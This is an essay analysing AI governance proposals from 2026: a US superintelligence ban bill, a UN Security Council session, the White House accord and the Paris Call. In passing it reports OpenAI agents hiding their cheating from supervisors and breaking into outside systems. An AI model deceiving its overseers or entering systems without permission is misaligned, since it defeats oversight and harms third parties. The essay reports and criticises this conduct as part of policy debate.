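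The sponsors may also want to outlaw some current models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Anyone who considers such systems too dangerous to build will not mind that a ban covers them. Governments can reasonably ban something for what it could do, despite Reason's objection, just as they would confiscate a private nuclear weapon before it exploded. But a criminal law must specify what it prohibits, and this list of traits doesn't separate a dangerous hacking system from an ordinary chatbot that can lie. Legislators could set a measurable threshold for each trait, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without help.

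### The pause and what follows it

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. According to Stan, it would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, much as a bank does from its regulator. Developers would submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

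A pause that depends on staffing could last a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president or a group of senators could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. A president could also end it by quickly filling those posts with loyalists and issuing a few weak rules. A fixed deadline that only Congress could extend would limit both tactics.

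Like any fixed compute limit, the pause would also weaken as algorithms improved. At the sixfold yearly rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fall below the limit in about fifteen and a half months. The bill's list of traits is vague compared with the clear compute limit, but it would still apply because it has no compute threshold.

A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could be forcibly dissolved, which they call the corporate death penalty. Dissolution is nearly impossible to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, and little of it was left when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Dissolution should require a court order, issued only after the company has exhausted its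 appeals.

### Who would control the department

The bill would make it illegal to own a superintelligence, which would prevent a chief executive from using one to overpower the government, one of the dangers that worry its sponsors. But it would also give the government great power over the companies, and most of that power would belong to the president.

The president would nominate the department's secretary, the Senate would vote on the nominee, and the president could dismiss the secretary at will, as with other cabinet members. The department would also have an advisory board of experts. The sponsors call the board's advice independent, but their summary gives the board no power to overrule the secretary.

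The broad list of banned traits makes this arrangement more dangerous. If nearly every leading developer breaks the law on the first day, the president's appointees can choose whom to punish. A president could prosecute a company that refused to help with domestic surveillance and ignore the same traits in a cooperating company's model. The secretary could also withhold a company's charter, which would stop it from selling advanced AI to anyone.

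Administrative law would provide some protection. Unless Congress made exceptions, the department would have to publish proposed rules, consider public comments and explain its decisions, and a court could strike down any that were arbitrary. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so they would decide for themselves what "could lead to" superintelligence means.

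These checks work better against unfair punishment than against favoritism. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, judges generally will not review an agency's refusal to enforce a law, so a company could not easily make the department act against the president's friends. Companies that complain of selective prosecution rarely win. Lawsuits also take time. Anthropic could keep selling to other customers during the almost six months it waited for Judge Lin's full ruling, but a company without a charter could not keep selling while it waited.

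A commission with members from both parties might be harder to misuse than a department with one secretary, though in 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let President Trump dismiss members of such commissions while lawsuits over the dismissals continued. Congress could protect companies and the public more reliably by giving some power to people outside the executive branch. For instance, the law could allow only a court to revoke a charter, and could give opposition members of Congress the right to see every enforcement decision and to sue when the department ignored an obvious violation.

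The ban might not bind the government itself. Its central prohibition applies to a "person," and the Supreme Court held in 2019 that this word normally excludes federal agencies unless Congress indicates otherwise. The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons adds to this concern, because American law forbids private citizens to build them but authorizes the government to produce them. The ban would still cover military contractors, so the armed forces could not simply order a superintelligence from Anthropic or OpenAI. But an agency with its own researchers and data centers might try to build one, and a president in charge of the country's only legal project would be a greater danger than the companies the bill restrains. Congress should make the ban explicitly cover federal agencies, including the military and the intelligence services.

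The department must supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so its officials would have access to the system beforehand and might also be tempted to keep a copy. Inspectors who answered to Congress or a court could watch the destruction and check for copies.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of the ban include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, thinks the current path will most likely end in existential catastrophe.

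The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2023 urged the Senate to create an AI agency, opposes the bill. He wrote *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) before the sponsors released the full text. He can accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by the United States alone would leave it behind. He also considers the bill naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and worries that authoritarians could exploit its rules.

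Marcus prefers language by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that would let developers keep building narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more capable general systems only after convincing an independent authority that they could align and control them. This would give companies a reason to do safety research, since success would let them continue, whereas under the Sanders-Casar bill only Congress could lift the ban. But Aguirre's version would let a captured authority approve a superintelligence for its allies. Requiring a vote of Congress is slower and more public, which is an advantage if the decision might be impossible to reverse. The ban need not be permanent, because any later Congress could repeal it.

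The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that the ban would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI, which it says could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their bill. Roll Call reports that the group called for a more measured approach. The Alliance wants Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable agreement.

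Casar acknowledges that some critics, including some in the technology industry, reject a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it US policy to seek such agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Sanders's comparison with Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan wanted that treaty, whereas the current White House opposes sweeping regulation. Congress can tell a president to seek an agreement but cannot make him negotiate seriously. The American pause would begin immediately, and Chinese developers could continue until an international agreement was reached.

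Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the trade publication Forkast calls it a "legislative marker" without cosponsors. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Members of Congress have also proposed milder measures. Common Dreams reports that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* outlines a Republican proposal based on companies' own safety frameworks and independent organizations that verify them. An earlier Senate bill, introduced by Josh Hawley in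 2025, set its threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold. Congress Docket notes that the energy secretary could change Hawley's definition only with congressional approval, a useful check that would also suit the Sanders-Casar bill.

### Laws that ban no level of capability

California, New York and the European Union have already passed laws on frontier AI, but they mostly require companies to disclose and manage risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Fortune reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

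The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold as the Sanders-Casar pause. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally counts as posing systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information from AI companies and has sent such requests to more than 30 of them, according to Forkast. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model and can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The EU bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not ban systems for exceeding a given level of general capability.

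Under these laws, a company whose agents broke into outside computers would have to report a serious incident and might pay a fine, but it could keep building stronger models. That is enough if officials can learn from accidents and tighten the rules in time, but not if the first serious accident is irreversible, the possibility Sanders and Casar want to exclude. The disclosure laws would still make their ban easier to enforce, because regulators need to know what companies are building.

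### A ban on self-improvement

In November Casar proposed a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its study of Anthropic. *Reason* reports that he then said on the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. The ban would last until people had better control of the technology.

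When the interviewer asked how this would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. If the new ban covered every AI that greatly accelerates research, it would raise the same problem as the list of traits. If it used Anthropic's definition, which requires a system to develop its successor without people, a company could comply by having one employee approve each step.

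A better version of the act would regulate what companies do with a model. Hospitals and programmers could still legally use Fable, but Anthropic would have to limit its own use of Fable to develop the next Claude. Congress could adopt the nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested, or Larsen and Dean's cap on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. Auditors could check compliance with either rule without deciding whether a model is smarter than people.

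Such a ban would target the process most likely to turn a three-month lead into an overwhelming one. It would also give officials less power than the larger bill, since they would have no reason to license ordinary AI products or prosecute people for possessing a model. But companies could still approach superintelligence more slowly, with people doing more of the research, and a government project outside the ban could overtake those companies. Even the skinny bill would therefore have to cover federal agencies.

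## The UN Security Council and the White House accord

On September 23, 2026, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the United Nations Security Council that companies could not manage AI's dangers alone. Six days later, leaders of six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House that left managing those dangers mostly to companies.

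### What the Council heard

France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting. Members had debated AI before, but *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was their first session specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents during the July break-in. On the day of the session, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

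Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards, a system for reporting serious incidents, and ways to evaluate frontier models and verify countries' commitments. According to the article, Altman wanted shared standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another of new vulnerabilities.

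Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the records of everything an AI agent did. He thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers could outmatch defenders and a handful of companies and countries could pull far ahead of the rest. He proposed more open-source AI, which would also help Hugging Face, a host of open models, and would give better tools to attackers as well as defenders.

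Amodei and Altman also urged the world not to let AI's power concentrate in one company or country, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman described one possible future as "a world where power is concentrated, decisions are opaque". He added that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

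Their specific requests would do little about this danger. A testing standard can show that a model is good at hacking, but it doesn't limit who may own the model or what its owner may order it to do. Altman had gone further in July, when he proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and give AI to countries and companies that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). He argued that no single country should dominate AI, but a forum that could cut a country off from the best AI would give the United States a great deal of power.

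Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, listed concentration of power as a risk alongside misuse and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, shared reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also said that "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies claiming they would slow down if they could were able to.

Altman partly agreed. He told the Council that OpenAI did not consider itself in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down alone before. This is hard to reconcile with the July letter OpenAI endorsed, which described intense pressure not to slow down alone. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week since their calls for pacing.

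### How the governments answered

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy and said countries must regulate it to avoid the worst. He wanted countries to write the rules together at the UN and set up a global system of oversight. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the executives' warnings "because they are right". He promised that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

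China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation but also criticized the United States without naming it. He warned against cliques that force countries to take sides and against major powers seeking "digital hegemony". He wanted every country to be free to choose its AI and promoted open-source models.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure. He welcomed discussion but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative similarly said that each country should decide its own controls, and added that any international dialogue should be among governments and proceed by consensus, according to the report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

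### What the Council can do

The Council could discuss AI even if the United States objected, because no country can veto a procedural decision such as what to put on the agenda. Going further takes more agreement. A presidential statement, which expresses the Council's common view, needs the consent of all fifteen members. These statements generally bind nobody but can still be hard to agree on. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were about to adopt their first on terrorism in five years after reportedly tense talks, partly over the wording on technology.

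A resolution needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member (the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France) votes against it. If fourteen members voted to inspect AI laboratories and the United States voted no, there would be no inspections. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but doesn't want to block it can abstain.

The Council has enormous power when its permanent members agree. Once it determines under Article 39 of the UN Charter that something threatens international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorize force under Chapter VII, and every UN member must carry out its decisions. Resolution 1373, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, ordered all countries to stop the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, ordered them to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

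Resolution 1540 is a good model for Amodei's first request. A similar resolution could require every country to criminalize using AI to develop a biological weapon, without requiring any great power to give up its lead in AI. But the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 mostly reviews what countries report about themselves and does not inspect laboratories. A resolution on AI could therefore lead to many new laws without anyone learning whether a particular model was safe.

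France argued that the Council should address AI because AI gives easier access to expertise that could be used for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. In September, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* found the Council poorly prepared to do so. Members have no regular source of technical advice and have not worked out when AI would count as a threat to peace under Article 39. They also struggle to assign responsibility, since the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors. In the July break-in, for example, a company's software carried out the attack without any government ordering it. The center saw no consensus among the permanent members for a new AI body, so it recommended regular briefings and better use of existing experts.

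After an earlier Council debate on AI, the Stimson Center, an American research organization, made the broader criticism that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that AI changes faster than diplomats can agree. The veto is a bigger problem than the slowness, because the United States and China have the leading AI companies and can each block any measure against themselves. If the five permanent members agreed on strict AI rules, they could impose them on 188 other countries, and each could then veto enforcement against itself. MIRI's draft treaty has the same flaw, though it gives a veto to only two countries.

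### The text of the accord

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord takes up one page and the signatures another. According to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The accord therefore concerns the models companies already build, as well as anything stronger.

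webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company must adopt:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
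3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards. They accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The second, third and fourth layers could help prevent a coup as well as an accident. An executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would have to get it past an internal team and an outside auditor, either of whom could alert the board. But the accord does not mention this danger, and a board cannot always restrain the person in charge. Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace its directors.

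Each company picks its own auditor, and none of the four layers specifies how much the auditor may see or requires the company to publish the findings. The collapse of Arthur Andersen shows the risk of such an arrangement. The firm audited Enron, an energy company that hid large debts, and in 2000 it earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and limiting what else they may sell to their clients, but the accord has no equivalent of either measure. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, which would be a stronger check if the companies follow through.

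The accord names no penalty for a breach and creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". Apart from the regular meetings, each company polices only itself, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

A company that ignored the accord might still get into legal trouble, because American law forbids businesses from deceiving their customers and shareholders can sue over false statements. But somebody would have to prove that the company had misled people, which is difficult if the audits stay private.

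*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord. Such a committee could put useful pressure on a careless company, but its members would owe their positions to the president, and no statute would limit what they could demand. The government had tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors only seven months earlier, so a company would take a hint from the White House seriously even if the accord imposed no penalty. The accord places no limits on how the government itself develops or uses AI.

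Even supporters of the accord reacted differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the AI race would reduce the danger. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

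### The American case against global governance

The administration emphasizes the benefits of AI. Trump expects it to be bigger than the industrial revolution and says he will not stifle it. Kratsios offered to share those benefits with America's allies and partners. On this view, a global regulator would delay new medicines and economic growth for everyone to prevent harms that may never occur.

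The second reason is China. Trump describes AI as a race with one winner and no "second place". A global agreement would constrain the leading country, and its rivals might sign and then cheat. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump was reluctant to do even that, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

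Third, Americans can vote out their own government but not an international body. Kratsios made this argument at a 2025 Council debate, where he rejected centralized control by international organizations and defended national independence. Finally, the administration expects companies to behave well because they need people to trust their products. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned".

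The argument about national independence is the best of these, but it applies only to a powerful central authority. Caplan's fear of a permanent world government is a reason to keep power divided among countries, and an agency that could decide who may build superintelligence would be hard to resist if the wrong people captured it. Most of what Amodei and Altman requested was far more modest, and a shared format for reporting incidents would not let the UN govern anyone. The United States accepted the same principle in its agreement with China.

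The argument from competition with rivals is weaker. If the United States leads "by a lot", as Trump says, it has time for some precautions, and a serious accident could harm it more than a few months' delay. Rivals could cheat on an agreement, but that is a reason to insist on verification. MIRI's draft treaty shows how much inspection that could require, though agreements with narrower aims would need less.

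Relying on the market also fails to protect people who never bought the product. Customers can leave a company whose AI works badly, which gives the company a reason to fix it. But OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face and the Australian government without permission. Neither was harmed as a customer, and neither can take its business away from every company whose AI might do the same.

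### China's proposals

China has argued for several years that AI needs international rules centered on the UN. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which called for equal rights to develop AI and opposed drawing ideological lines between countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. China wants such cooperation to help poorer countries acquire AI as well as manage its risks.

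Open models from China appeal to countries that cannot build frontier models. These countries can run them on their own computers, so nobody can cut off their access, and the best of them trail the leading American models by only months. Open models weaken American companies' control over the technology. They also make misuse harder to prevent, since a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

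China's proposals would constrain the Chinese government very little. They emphasize each country's right to choose, which leaves Beijing free to decide how its companies and security services use AI. An organization based in Shanghai would also probably give China influence that other members could not easily resist. The United States and China disagree about whether the world needs new AI institutions, but neither has offered to let foreign inspectors examine its most advanced projects.

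### From New York to Paris

Two days before the Council session, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*. In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on the risks a company may take. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

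The alerts are the most useful part. If similar alerts had worked in July, a company attacked by another company's agents might have learned sooner where the attack came from. But the phrase "where appropriate" doesn't specify who decides whether a test is appropriate, and if the developer decides, it can skip the test most likely to delay a release.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has pressed for something broader. At the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, he described AI's rapid spread as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In his farewell address to the General Assembly in September, he called for "responsible pacing". On November 23 he asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI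 risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues.

A year is very little time. Intelsat took two years to set up, although its members were friendly and postponed the hardest questions. Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

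| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who verifies? | Who enforces? | Does it constrain governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Security Council resolution under Chapter VII, if members passed one | Yes, for every UN member | Whoever the Council appoints | UN members, through sanctions or force | Yes, but permanent members can veto enforcement against themselves |
| White House accord | No | Each company's staff and chosen auditor | Each company's board | No |
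| Paris Call | No | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Nobody | Very little |
| Guterres's framework | Undecided | An independent body, still to be designed | Undecided | Undecided |

Governments could enforce rules without the Council by controlling their own markets. Aguirre, who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI companies and exclude those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He would also make executives criminally liable for significant harm. The European Union can already order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. If several countries adopted the same rules, a company would find it harder to leave all their markets than to leave one, and neither the United States nor China could veto their joint action.

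Excluding a company from a market, though, would not stop it from using a model inside its own laboratory, where an intelligence explosion would probably begin. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs, and a country that shut out the best AI could lack defenses against people who had it. Market rules would work best for getting information, since a company that wants to sell in France or Canada can give auditors access without giving up anything it needs to compete.

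### How companies have kept earlier promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing before release and better protection of model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was 53% overall and only 17% on protecting weights. The 17% figure probably understates the companies' security, because they have good reason not to describe their defenses, but it means outsiders could not confirm that most of them had kept that commitment.

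More companies made similar pledges later. In connection with the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic noted that more than 16 frontier companies had committed to follow safety and security plans, and that its own plan, from September 2023, was the first. The pledges led several companies that had no published plan to write one, but they were less effective at getting companies to hold back a product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until April.

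The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. On the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an internal team like the one in the accord's second layer can identify a danger and still have no effect. But OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed embarrassing incidents.

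Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that such goodwill is enough, because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. A company may keep its promises for years and then break one when a rival is about to overtake it, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous. Outsiders now learn about most failures from the company itself or from a leak. Without waiting for a law, the six companies could name their auditors, state what those auditors may examine and publish the auditors' conclusions on a fixed date each year. Outsiders would then at least see if a company dropped its audits or restricted its auditor.
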